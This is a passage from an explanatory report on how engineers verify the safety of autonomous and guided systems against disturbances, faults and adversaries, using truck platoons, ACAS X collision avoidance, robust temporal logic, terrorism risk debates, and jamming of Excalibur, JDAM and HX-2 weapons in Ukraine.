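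Suppose the lead truck falsely reports a steady speed while braking as hard as it can, and the follower's own radar detects the braking half a second later. If the gap is 2.5 metres and both trucks brake at 6 m/s², they collide about 1.1 seconds after the lead truck starts to brake, at a closing speed of 3 metres per second. The 12.5-metre gap prevents a collision if both trucks really can brake equally hard. But a truck that reports a false speed may also report a false braking capacity. If the lead truck has reported 6 m/s² but can brake at 8 m/s², only the 25.5-metre gap still protects the follower.

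Even this gap protects the follower only if its radar works, the lead truck cannot slow by more than 8 m/s², and the follower never brakes late or speeds up because of a message. It may brake early because of one. If the lead truck hits a bridge pillar and stops almost at once, the last term of the formula disappears and the safe gap becomes 64.6 metres. A false warning of braking is less dangerous to the follower, which drops back. Repeated false warnings could still keep the platoon from making progress, and drivers behind would have to react to each one.

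### Four kinds of model

In the 25.5-metre calculation, the lead truck may brake at any moment and at any strength up to a limit. This is one of four common ways to model a party that engineers do not control.

| Kind of model | The lead truck | What the analysis can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Brakes at a fixed moment, at a fixed strength | What happens in that one case |
| Probabilistic | Brakes hard with a known probability | How likely a collision is |
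| Nondeterministic | May do anything within stated limits, with no probabilities | Whether anything within the limits causes a collision |
| Adversarial | Chooses its moves against the follower, which has choices of its own | Whether the follower has a strategy that always avoids a collision |

Platzer told Muehlhauser that the right kind of model "depends on the exact purpose" of the model, and that each kind is much better than the others in some situations. In the European train-control model, a braking point that worked in a few simulations led to a collision at a slightly higher speed, which shows the risk of relying on single cases. Platzer explained that any one number for such a value can be safe only within a range of the other values, such as speed and braking power. In an invented example, a train travelling at 40 metres per second that slows at 0.8 m/s² needs 1,000 metres to stop.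 If it goes 5 per cent faster and starts to brake at the same point, it passes the intended stopping place at 46 kilometres per hour and overruns by about 100 metres. A proof that keeps speed as a symbol gives the braking point as a formula, so the designers can see how it must change with speed.

Probabilities suit questions about average cost or wear, but they can mislead in questions about safety. Fulton and Platzer (2018) argue in *Safe AI for CPS* that a designer cannot safely ignore a disturbance just because it has only a 5 per cent chance of occurring, since it may well occur at some point on a long drive. If a disturbance has an independent 5 per cent chance of occurring each time a truck brakes, it is over 99 per cent likely to occur at least once in a hundred brakings.

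In one example of a nondeterministic model, a car has to stop before a fixed obstacle, and a disturbance can weaken its brakes by any amount up to a limit. The car must always keep its distance from the obstacle greater than v²/(2(B − d)), where v is its speed, B is its braking strength and d is the worst disturbance. With B at 6 m/s² and d at 1 m/s², a car travelling at 25 m/s needs more than 62.5 metres, compared with 52.1 metres without the disturbance. The proof covers every pattern of disturbance within the limit, including any that an adversary would choose.

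If a system's rules are fixed and the question is whether it is safe, a nondeterministic model and an adversarial model with the same limits give the same answer. The two differ when the system still has decisions to make, because engineers then need to know whether it can always find a good response to what the environment does. Aircraft collision avoidance is a well-studied example.

### Collision avoidance in aircraft

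The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and advises them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. Its advice comes from a very large table of scores that a computer optimised in advance. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) examines the table in three steps.

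1. For each kind of advice they worked out a safe region, meaning the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice avoids a near collision. A near collision means that the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically (about 150 and 30 metres).
2. They proved with a theorem prover that the safe regions are correct.
3. They compared the regions with the table's advice at all of its roughly 649 billion points.

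The proof assumes that the other aircraft, called the intruder, flies in a straight line at constant speed and has no collision-avoidance system of its own. It also assumes that the pilot's own aircraft does not turn and has perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds. The pilot must start to follow most kinds of advice within five seconds and keep following it. Jeannin and colleagues defend the straight-line assumption by arguing that most aircraft fly straight most of the time.

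Even under these friendly conditions, the comparison found about 15 billion points (2.3 per cent) where the advice was unsafe although safer advice was available, given a three-second delay before the pilot responded. The other 97.7 per cent include points from which no advice could prevent a near collision.

In one case the intruder is 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher, descending at 3,000 feet a minute while the pilot's aircraft climbs at the same rate. If both continue, they will be about 1,000 feet apart vertically when their paths cross. The table's advice is "do not climb". The pilot levels off, the intruder keeps descending, and about 20 seconds later they are 67 feet apart vertically. Jeannin and colleagues traced the error mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing, which the developers then began improving.

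The 2.3 per cent is a share of the table's points, not of the flights that would receive bad advice. The points lie closer together in dangerous situations, and the analysis rejects any advice that is unsafe if followed forever, even where ACAS X would correct it a few seconds later. Some cases are also marginal, such as one that counts as a near collision because the vertical separation is 99.84 feet. However, the study checked only the listed points, not the advice ACAS X calculates between them.

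Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, weakened the assumption about the intruder. They modelled the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. The intruder may change its vertical speed, and in one model its horizontal direction, in whatever way is worst for the other aircraft. They do not expect a real pilot to seek a collision, but the worst case also covers two pilots who get in each other's way while trying to avoid one. For each model, they found conditions and proved that, under them, the other aircraft always has a manoeuvre that prevents a near collision.

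They still had to assume a limit on the intruder's acceleration, because no strategy can escape a more agile aircraft. Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude and one climbs away with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity. If the intruder does nothing, they are 30 metres apart after about 5 seconds. If the intruder follows with half that acceleration, reaching 30 metres takes about 7 seconds, and if it matches the acceleration, they never separate. A weaker assumption about the intruder therefore requires the pilot to start the escape earlier.

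Guarantees are similarly limited when the table is replaced with a neural network, a program that learns its responses from examples. Julian (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, proved such networks safe when aircraft movement was tightly restricted, but found potentially unsafe encounters when the restrictions were looser. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) checked a network against a safe region from the earlier proofs and found that it could unsafely switch from telling a pilot to climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more to telling the pilot to descend at the same rate.

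### Losing part of a guarantee

A system can respond to a broken assumption only if it detects the break. Dennis used one description of the driver's expected behaviour both to verify the cruise-control program and to build a monitor that runs alongside it. In a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, the monitor correctly reported that the assumption had failed. Designers must decide separately how the car should respond. Fulton and Platzer describe a learning controller that may take only actions proven safe while its model of the world is accurate. When a monitor finds a mismatch, the controller may take any action and is rewarded for bringing events back into line with the model. This worked quickly in experiments, but during the mismatch the safety guarantee holds only if something limits the mismatch's size.

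Graceful degradation means planning in advance which part of the guarantee will survive. Herlihy and Wing (1991) made this precise with the "relaxation lattice", a family of specifications, one for each set of conditions that may still hold. The specification is stricter when more conditions hold, and the program must meet the preferred specification while all of them hold. *Using Architectural Properties to Model System-Wide Graceful Degradation* (Shelton and Koopman, 2002) summarises the idea as relaxing the requirements as failures occur. For the two trucks, the specification could be that they never touch and that the gap is no longer than it needs to be.

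| Conditions that still hold | Longest gap allowed |
|---|---|
| Fast radio and equal brakes | 2.5 m |
| Equal brakes only | 12.5 m |
| Fast radio only | 15.5 m |
| Neither | 25.5 m |

The platoon saves less fuel in the lower rows of the table, but it stays safe. With n conditions there can be 2ⁿ specifications, or 1,024 for ten conditions, so designers have to group them. Moving from one row to the next is also a problem. A follower at 2.5 metres that loses its radio needs several seconds to drop back to 12.5 metres, and if the lead truck brakes hard in that time, they may collide. The short gap is therefore safe only on the assumption that the radio does not fail just before an emergency.

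Computer networks have the same problem. In *Graceful degradation via versions*, Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007) observe that fault-tolerant systems usually assume a limit on how many parts fail at once, and that real failures sometimes exceed it. They offer three specifications for what a system should still do when that happens.

A designer who uses a relaxation lattice has to write down every fallback. Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, wanted the fallbacks to follow from the original formula, because they expected that environment assumptions would "inevitably" fail. Their principle is that a small violation of A should cause at most a small violation of G. Ordinary linear temporal logic, a standard language for properties of endless runs, writes □p for "p always holds" and ◇p for "p holds at some time". In that logic □p is either true or false. Tabuada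 and Neider distinguish one way of satisfying it and four ways of violating it, from best to worst:

| How often p holds | Notation |
|---|---|
| Always | □p |
| Always from some moment on, after some failures | ◇□p |
| Again and again, but it also keeps failing | □◇p |
| At some time, but never again after some moment | ◇p |
| Never | None of the above |

In the new logic, an implication is fully true when the grade of the guarantee is at least as good as the grade of the assumption. Let p be "the radio works" and q be "the gap is at its target". Then □p ⇒ □q means four things: if the radio always works, the gap is always at its target; if the radio works from some moment on, the gap is at its target from some moment on; if the radio works infinitely often, the gap is at its target infinitely often; and if the radio ever works, the gap is at its target at least once. In ordinary logic, the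 formula means only the first of these.

If the formula is less than fully true, its grade is still useful because it equals the grade the guarantee reached. The extra detail makes checking harder. A standard method builds an automaton, a kind of state diagram, whose size can grow as 2ⁿ for a formula with n parts, and the 2015 version of the new logic raised this to 5ⁿ. For ten parts, 2ⁿ is 1,024 and 5ⁿ is almost 10 million. Anevlavis and colleagues lowered the bound to 3ⁿ, or about 59,000 for ten parts, for a large class of formulas, and found little extra computation in their experiments.

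However, the grades are coarse. One late message and a million late messages both count as finitely many failures, so the logic does not require a short radio outage to have a short effect. The grades also suit some guarantees better than others. A gap that is briefly too short can recover, but if q is "the trucks are not touching", a crash after which someone pulls the trucks apart gets the second-best grade. Engineers would still need an ordinary guarantee against collisions, with assumptions that also hold in the bad scenarios.

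A contract can include quantities where they matter. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes such contracts for agents built on language models. If an assumption fails by no more than a set tolerance, the guarantee may weaken at most in proportion. For the trucks, at 25 metres per second, each extra tenth of a second of delay uses up 2.5 metres of spare gap, which is a proportional loss. Once no spare gap is left, the loss is no longer proportional, because the next delay causes a collision.

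### Whether results from perfect conditions carry over

Sofia, Mendez and colleagues at fortiss, a research institute in Munich, wrote *Software-Defined Defence* (August 2026), a white paper on adapting civilian software methods for military use. They argue that results from testing a model only in nominal conditions give "no evidence of how it behaves once an adversary is actively present". Elsewhere in the paper they warn, more mildly, that tests of normal and unusual cases are not enough.

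The strict version is right about any guarantee that depends on something the adversary can change. The proof that the 2.5-metre gap is safe assumes that messages are true, so it does not cover a lead truck that sends false ones. The strict version is also largely right about learned components, such as the target-identification models that Sofia and colleagues have in mind. Engineers usually validate these on samples, and an adversary can look for inputs that the samples missed.

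A safety result proved without considering an adversary can still hold against one. Suppose an engineer who has never thought about hostile trucks proves that 25.5 metres is enough for a follower that uses only its own radar. The proof does not rely on messages, so it remains valid when the messages are false. To check whether a result carries over, engineers can list every assumption in the proof and ask which ones the adversary could make false. If there are none, the result holds without a new proof. Engineers would need a separate analysis for an adversary who can blind the radar or tamper with the brakes.

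Measurements can carry over in the same way. If a loaded truck slows at 6 m/s² on dry asphalt in a track test, a forged message does not change that figure, and the follower's safe gap depends on it in every scenario.

Failures carry over even more reliably than successes. An adversary who can interfere with messages can also leave them alone, so two trucks that collide when every message is honest and on time can also collide when an adversary is present. The unsafe advice in the ACAS X table was found in an analysis where the intruder flew straight and had no hostile intent. An intruder that is free to manoeuvre can still fly straight, so those situations remain dangerous.

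Liveness properties rarely hold once their assumptions fail. A truck that needs the leader's permission to join a platoon will wait forever if someone jams every reply, even if it joined successfully in earlier tests. Safety is easier to keep when the system can give up safely, as the truck can by staying out of the platoon. An aircraft has no such option because it cannot stop in the air, so even its safety depends on finding a manoeuvre that works.

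## How an adversary differs from bad weather and broken parts

Radio noise, a broken transmitter and a jammer can all cut off a truck's messages. Engineers have to treat these causes separately because they need different information to judge how likely each one is and how much harm it can do.

Engineers describe a disturbance by its size and frequency, for example gusts above 80 kilometres per hour on five days a year. Faults also have a frequency, such as one failed transmitter per 50,000 hours of driving. But engineers have to describe an adversary by its aims, abilities and knowledge, and it may act differently once they improve the defence.

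| | Radio noise (disturbance) | Broken transmitter (fault) | Jammer (adversary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What engineers estimate | How strong the noise is and how often it occurs | How often transmitters break, and what they do then | What the jammer wants, knows and can do |
| After engineers add a second radio channel | Noise is as common as before | Each transmitter breaks as often as before | The jammer may block both channels, or attack the radar instead |

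How people use a system can change how often faults occur. For example, trucks that brake harder wear out their brakes sooner. But brakes are not more likely to fail at a particular moment just because a failure then would cause a collision.

As the example of the car with weakened brakes showed, a proof that covers every disturbance within a limit also covers an adversary who can only choose among those disturbances. The difference between an adversary and bad weather or broken parts matters when engineers rely on how often disturbances occur, or when an adversary can do something outside the limit.

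### Average risk and worst-case risk

If scenarios occur by chance, engineers calculate the overall failure rate by multiplying each scenario's frequency by its failure rate and adding the results. The following figures for a platoon are invented.

| Scenario | Share of runs | Failure rate | Failures per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, radio working | 99% | 0.01% | 0.99 |
| Heavy rain | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.09 |
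| Radio silent during emergency braking | 0.1% | 50% | 5.00 |
| All | 100% | | 6.08 |

If an adversary can choose the scenario, the risk is the highest failure rate among the scenarios it can cause. An adversary who can jam the radio whenever the lead truck brakes hard makes the platoon fail in half of its runs, which is more than 800 times the average rate. If the adversary can only wet the road, the platoon fails in 0.1 per cent of runs.

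The better repair can also depend on which of the two measures is used. Suppose a better antenna would make radio silence ten times rarer, while better braking software would cut the failure rate during silence from 50 to 5 per cent. Either would reduce the average to about 1.6 failures per 10,000 runs. But if a jammer can still block the signal, the failure rate stays at 50 per cent with the better antenna and falls to 5 per cent with the better software.

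### The argument that adversarial conditions are different in kind

If a system's failure rate varies greatly between scenarios, and an adversary can influence which scenario occurs and has some idea which ones are bad for the system, then four things that engineers normally rely on no longer hold.

**Failures are no longer independent.** Suppose the lead truck sends ten messages a second and noise destroys one in a hundred at random. The chance of losing all ten messages in a given second is 1 in 10²⁰, but a jammer can cause this by pressing a switch. A tunnel can also block every message, but it is on the map, while a jammer can be switched on just as the lead truck brakes.

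The Department of Defense warns that small but clever changes to the input of a learned component can easily deceive it. Such changes hardly ever arise by chance, so random testing is unlikely to find them, but an adversary who has found one can use it every time.

**Past frequencies no longer predict future events.** Much of the debate about this comes from research on terrorism. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an invented record of two types of attack, A and B.

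| Attackers | Successes with A | Successes with B |
|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as often as A for both groups. A has the better total only because the well-trained attackers nearly always chose it. A defender who has only the totals will conclude that A is about four times as likely to succeed, and will strengthen the defence against A. If the new defence drives attackers from A to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

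**Tests show the adversary what to avoid.** Brown and Cox also imagine that experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and that the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker rejects the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably would not work. The attacker carries out the third, so the ranking is wrong because the attacker knew it. Unlike the weather, someone who wants to stop a platoon could use a published test report in the same way, or be persuaded by it to give up.

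### Objections to the argument

Real adversaries have limited means. In the platoon example, let q be the share of runs in which a jammer silences the radio during emergency braking. The failure rate is then about 0.5q + 0.0006, which is about 0.56 per cent if q is 1 per cent and reaches 50 per cent only if the jammer succeeds in every run. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* criticises officials who concentrate on worst cases, neglect probability and exaggerate what terrorists can do. It calculates that the increase in US domestic security spending after the attacks of September 2001 would be worth its cost only if it stopped 1,667 otherwise successful attacks of a given size every year.

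This is a good reason not to assume that q is 1. But the original average of 6 failures in 10,000 is based on a q of zero, and a jammer who succeeds in one run in 800 doubles that average. To estimate q, engineers need to know who would want to stop the trucks and how many jammers those people own. Weather records and parts catalogues don't contain this information.

Many attacks also resemble faults. A truck that widens its gap soon enough whenever it stops receiving messages is protected against both a jammer and a broken transmitter. Work on faults therefore covers much of what an adversary might do, as long as it does not assume that faults are rare or independent. A design that tolerates only one failed sensor, because two seldom fail together, will not protect against someone who blinds two.

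Analysts can sometimes estimate the frequency of attacks, too. Schneier, in *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1*, quotes a calculation that deaths from terrorism in the United States and Canada would have to rise 35-fold before the annual risk of death reached 1 in 100,000, which puts the risk at about 1 in 3.5 million. *Danger Zone*, a review of terrorism risk published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes a study that modeled attacks in Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand by assuming that each attack makes further attacks more likely for a time. Such figures can help a government set a budget. They are less useful to an engineer deciding which weakness of a particular truck to repair, because a national total can stay steady while attackers move from one target to another, and because a new kind of vehicle has no record of attacks.

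### Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence

The US Department of Homeland Security has used a formula that treats attacks much like accidents:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

The risk of an attack can be calculated by multiplying threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that an attack succeeds if it takes place), and consequence (the resulting loss). Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objects that the formula does not adjust for correlations between the three numbers, and that the risks it produces cannot simply be added together. Cox also argues that the scores do not show how best to divide a budget and that the numbers are subjective and ambiguous.

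Average rates can be misleading when attacks are correlated with weaknesses. In an invented example, a platoon's backup radar is out of service one day in ten. An attack succeeds half the time on those days and never on the others, so the average success rate is 5 per cent. Attackers strike on one day in ten. Multiplying the averages gives a successful attack on one day in 200. But if the attackers know when the radar is out and strike only then, they succeed on one day in 20. An analyst would get the right answer by using the success rate on the days attackers strike. However, the operator could not use that figure to predict what happens after the radar is repaired, because the attackers might find another weakness.

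Cox prefers two-level models. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that gives the best result after that response.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defend the use of attack probabilities in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They argue that analysts can estimate these probabilities from current defences and what they know of terrorists' motives and abilities, then reassess them after each new defence. They add that numbers prevent misunderstandings. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but the State Department had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase, their figures ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

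Brown and Cox reply that a careful estimate can still mislead if the attacker learns something before acting. In their example, attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B 60 per cent. The attacker has the resources for only one and cares only about succeeding. Without a defence, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can reduce this either to 100,000 for one type of attack or to 200,000 for both. The expected deaths below follow from these figures.

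| What the attacker can find out first | Protect against A | Protect against B | Protect partly against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the last row, the attacker chooses A if both would work. Conventional analysis recommends protecting against B, the one more likely to succeed, and this is best if the attacker can't find out anything. In the other two rows, partial protection against both is better. Brown and Cox recommend that a defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out should choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Here, that is also partial protection against both.

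Ezell objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot consider information that only the terrorists have. *Danger Zone* objects instead that the critics assume attackers know how defenders assign probabilities, and that their argument leads to calculating no probabilities at all. It recommends Bayesian methods, which begin with an analyst's judgement and update it as evidence arrives. The objection is reasonable against the example of the five ranked attacks, where the attacker knows the ranking, but it does not answer the example in the table, where the attacker never sees the defender's estimates and the defender still uses probabilities.

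In its *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), the National Research Council largely agreed with Cox about the formula. It found multiplication inadequate for estimating terrorism risk, but judged the department's models of floods, earthquakes and hurricanes to be near the state of the art. For floods, analysts have decades of river measurements and can extend them using traces that older floods left in the landscape. A weak levee also doesn't make a river more likely to rise, whereas a weak defense can attract an attacker. However, the council acknowledged that full game-theoretic methods, which model both sides' choices, were not yet ready for problems of realistic complexity. For autonomous systems, a sensible compromise is to add up frequencies for weather and broken parts and to report the worst case for an adversary separately.

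### The adversary model

A worst-case analysis needs to limit the adversary, because an adversary that can do anything can defeat any system. The adversary model, which is part of the environment assumption, sets these limits by specifying what the adversary can see, what it can change and what resources it has.

| | A weaker adversary | A stronger adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Can see | The trucks, from the roadside | Also every radio message and the trucks' control software |
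| Can change | Can block messages | Can also blind the follower's radar |
| Can afford | One jammer, for ten seconds | Several jammers, for the whole journey |

The two-truck calculation shows why a guarantee depends on such limits. At 25 metres per second, with equal brakes and a half-second delay, a follower that relies on its own radar needs a gap of 12.5 metres. If an adversary blinds the radar for T seconds, starting when the lead truck brakes, and the follower keeps its speed until it can see again, the safe gap becomes 12.5 + 25T metres. That is 37.5 metres for one second of blindness and 112.5 metres for four. If the model sets no limit on T, no gap is long enough. Engineers must then either justify a limit, perhaps from the range and power of the equipment an attacker could buy, or make the truck slow down when its radar goes blank.

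The model also has to include what the adversary knows. A design may be safe only because the adversary does not know when the follower's radar restarts. Assuming that the adversary has read the software is more cautious, since a former employee could pass it on. The model has to include the adversary's aims too, since a thief who wants the cargo has a reason to stop the trucks but not to wreck them.

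If a threat model gives the adversary unrealistic abilities, engineers may abandon a useful system over an attack that nobody could carry out.

### Searching for the worst case

Once engineers have an adversary model, software can search for the hardest test it allows. Akella, Ahmadi and colleagues (2023), in *Barrier-Based Test Synthesis for Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Timed Reach-Avoid Specifications*, treat the search as a game between a tester and a robot that has to reach a goal in time without hitting anything. The tester might control where the obstacles are. The method works as follows:

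1. Engineers write one function that is positive when the robot is inside the goal area, and another that is positive when it is clear of an obstacle.
2. They list everything the tester may change, such as the positions an obstacle may take. This list is the feasible test space.
3. For the robot's present position and each possible obstacle position, the software works out which of the robot's commands meet a condition that keeps it clear of the obstacle.
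4. Among those safe commands, it finds the one that brings the robot closer to the goal fastest. The slower this best progress is, the harder the test. If there is no safe command, the test gets the worst possible score.
5. The software selects the obstacle position with the lowest score. The robot then moves, and the software repeats the calculation from the new position.

In symbols, the tester chooses

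d* = the d that minimises [the maximum, over safe commands u, of progress(x, d, u)]

where x is the robot's state and d is the obstacle's position. Suppose a robot can go left, straight on or right, with progress of 0.6, 1.0 and 0.8 towards its goal, and an obstacle can block two neighbouring directions. If it blocks left and straight on, the robot can still go right and make progress of 0.8. If it blocks straight on and right, the best remaining progress is 0.6, so the tester puts the obstacle there.

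The calculation uses what the robot can physically do and does not need its control program, so engineers can give the same kind of test to competing programs. Akella and colleagues proved that, under stated conditions, a hardest test exists for each state of the robot and that their method selects one.

The first example from Akella and colleagues shows why the feasible test space needs limits. For each of 1,000 random starting states in a simulation with one obstacle, the software found a test with the lowest possible score. In the examples they illustrated, it put the obstacle on top of the robot. No control program could have passed such a test, and Li, Sifakis and colleagues criticise driving tests that are unfair in the same way. Akella and colleagues then restricted where obstacles could go and used the improved method to test a four-legged robot among moving obstacles.

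The method also optimizes only for the present moment. The obstacle position that slows the robot most now may leave it a clear path later, whereas an adversary that planned ahead might let it enter a dead end and then close the exit. Akella and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the hardest test at each moment may not produce the hardest series of tests overall. They did not search over whole sequences of commands because that calculation is much harder and might have no guaranteed solution.

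Some tests are called "adversarial" although they involve no opponent. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which looks for conditions where a small change turns success into failure. In one simulation, an underwater vehicle had to reach a goal and return before its battery ran out. The tool varied the positions of three square obstacles, each 400 metres wide. After each batch of runs, it estimated how performance depended on those positions, then chose new ones where performance seemed to change sharply or where it had little data. Testers can use the results to decide which conditions deserve an expensive trial at sea, but not to judge whether anyone could or would arrange the obstacles that way.

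### Pedestrians, selfish drivers and trading programs

A pedestrian might step in front of a robotaxi, knowing that it will brake. If the property being tested is that the car hits nobody, the pedestrian is not an adversary, because they are relying on the brakes to work. If the property is that the passenger arrives on time, the answer depends on the pedestrian's aim. Someone who only wants to cross the road delays the car as a side effect, but someone who stands in front of it to trap the passenger is an adversary. Engineers therefore have to specify the property before they can identify the adversary.

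Even pedestrians who mean no harm can make a risk estimate based on frequencies inaccurate. If people learn that robotaxis always stop, more of them may step out in front of the cars, and the frequency that engineers measured before the service began will be too low. The engineers would have to measure it again whenever the cars' behaviour changed.

A selfish driver who cuts into a platoon's 15-metre gap fits none of the three definitions. The driver chose to do it, so it is not a disturbance. It is not a fault because nothing has broken, and there is no adversary because the driver gains nothing from a collision. Engineers can model the driver as someone trying to complete their own journey, as Guo and colleagues did with their examiner at its lowest setting, or they can assume the driver might make any manoeuvre a car is physically capable of. A proof based on the second assumption would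 cover both selfish and hostile drivers, but it might require a gap so long that the platoon saves no fuel.

A competitor's trading program can be an adversary without any malice. Suppose it detects that another firm's program is about to buy a large number of shares, buys them first and sells them to that firm at a higher price. It profits at the other firm's expense and selects its trades for that reason. It is therefore an adversary with respect to whether the firm buys at a good price, but not with respect to whether the firm's program keeps running, because it needs that program to buy its shares. A test that only checked whether the program could survive attempts to crash it would miss this competitor.

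## What happened when systems tested without an adversary met one

The best-documented cases come from the war in Ukraine, where Russian forces jam guided shells, bombs and drones, and from the board game Go, where researchers have trained programs to exploit stronger ones. Some of these systems had already been tested against a jammer or an opponent, but ran into trouble when they faced a different one that had time to find their weaknesses.

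### Excalibur shells

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself to coordinates the crew enters before firing. In flight, it estimates its position by adding up its own movements and corrects the estimate with GPS signals. It makes few decisions, but it depends on an outside signal much as a platoon truck depends on the radio. An adversary can drown out the GPS signal with noise (jamming) or imitate it with false data (spoofing).

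The US Army tested one version of the Excalibur shell in Arizona in early 2014. DOT&E's *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*, a report by the Pentagon's testing office, states that the shells met their accuracy requirement of 10 metres with and without GPS jamming. Half of them landed within 2 metres of the aim point. Older versions had also worked well in combat in Iraq and Afghanistan.

In Ukraine, the shells' hit rate fell from more than 50 per cent in early 2023 to below 10 per cent some months later, according to confidential Ukrainian assessments reported by The Washington Post in May 2024. The assessments attributed the drop to Russian jamming. Kyiv Post, drawing on a New York Times report, says the figures cover nearly 3,000 shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023, with the hit rate falling from 55 per cent in January to 6 per cent in August.

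The size of the fall is uncertain. Ukrainian crews fired far fewer shells in the later months, and observers did not see where many of them landed. Suppose a crew fires 100 shells and observers see 50 of them land, three on target. The observed hit rate is 6 per cent, but the true rate could be anything from 3 to 53 per cent, depending on where the other 50 landed. The reported costs also don't quite match a fall from 55 to 6 per cent, which would multiply the cost of each hit by nine at a constant price per shell. The reported cost rose about sixfold, from $300,000 to $1.9 million. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress that the rate fell from 70 to 6 per cent in six weeks. Other experts who spoke to the Daily Caller News Foundation agreed that the shells had become less effective but disputed by how much.

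Jamming may not explain the whole decline. Guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, including some that do not use GPS, and The Washington Post found no clear reason for this. Kyiv Post suggests that crews may have entered inaccurate target positions or heights, or skipped some of the programming the shell requires. It also notes that neither newspaper explained how close a shell had to land to count as a hit.

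A senior US defence official told The Washington Post that the Pentagon had expected Russian jamming to defeat some guided weapons. The official said the Pentagon and the manufacturers had sometimes provided solutions within hours or days, but gave no examples. Ukrainian officials said the United States had stopped supplying Excalibur about six months before the article appeared.

The Army included jamming in its 2014 tests of the shell, but passing was evidence only about the jammers used in Arizona, and Russian forces could adjust theirs as the war went on. The New York Times quoted Patt's estimate that a new weapon in Ukraine works at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear.

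### A guided bomb with a planned fallback

The JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, has a form of graceful degradation. According to US Air Force figures quoted in Kyiv Post, half of the bombs should land within 5 metres of the target when GPS works. Without GPS, half should still land within 30 metres if the flight lasts no more than 100 seconds and the aircraft passes on good GPS data at release.

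Ukraine began using the bombs in February 2023. Within weeks, Russian jamming had reduced their success rate, and bombs were missing by 20 metres to about 1.2 kilometres. The larger misses far exceed the 30 metres expected of the fallback. One possible reason is that the fallback assumes the aircraft can give the bomb encrypted GPS data, as Western jets do. Kyiv Post notes that it is unclear whether Ukraine's Soviet-designed jets can do this. Another is that the 30-metre figure applies when the signal is missing, whereas a false signal can lead a bomb further astray.

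The manufacturer delivered an improved JDAM in May 2023 that resisted jamming better. Russian forces stepped up their countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July, though it was above 60 per cent for much of the year. Because the JDAM's accuracy fell, partly recovered and fell again, no single figure for "accuracy under jamming" would describe it.

### Attack drones in trials and at the front

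The HX-2 is a one-way attack drone that uses AI to find targets. Once a pilot has confirmed a target, the drone flies to it by itself. Its German maker, Helsing (2026), said in January 2026 that the drone's hit rate in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya was at or very close to 100 per cent.

Within two weeks, Politico's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026) disclosed internal German defence ministry data from the front, which showed that the drone had reached its target in 5 of 14 deployments. According to the data, most of the failures were due to technical problems, such as unstable video and limited ability to pick out targets, so this may not be a simple case of an adversary defeating a system that had passed its tests. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine*, however, blames Russian jamming.

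Other accounts of the front-line tests make the cause harder to identify. According to a German defence ministry presentation, which Kyiv Post describes from a Bloomberg report, only a quarter of the HX-2s in one Ukrainian regiment's tests could launch, and Helsing's drones for Ukraine lacked the AI components for guidance and target recognition. According to Militarnyi's *WELT* report, Bloomberg's sources traced the failed launches to the catapult, which is unrelated to jamming. But RBC-Ukraine reports that three sources also told Bloomberg that jamming near the front repeatedly cut the link between Helsing's drones and their operators. The two explanations overlap, because an already unstable video link is presumably easier to jam.

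Helsing rejected many of these findings and said it did not know of the presentation. A ministry spokeswoman said the ministry's management had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation. Helsing also argued that too few drones had flown at the front to draw reliable conclusions about their performance.

That objection is right about the exact rate. If the 14 deployments were a fair sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true hit rate would run from about 13 to 65 per cent. But the sample is large enough to show that the drone was not performing as it had in the trials. If its true hit rate had been 90 per cent and the flights had been independent, the chance of five hits or fewer would have been about one in a million. The flights may not have been independent, since one bad batch or badly adjusted ground station could have spoiled several. In that case the chance would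 have been higher, but the gap would still need an explanation.

The later results are better.

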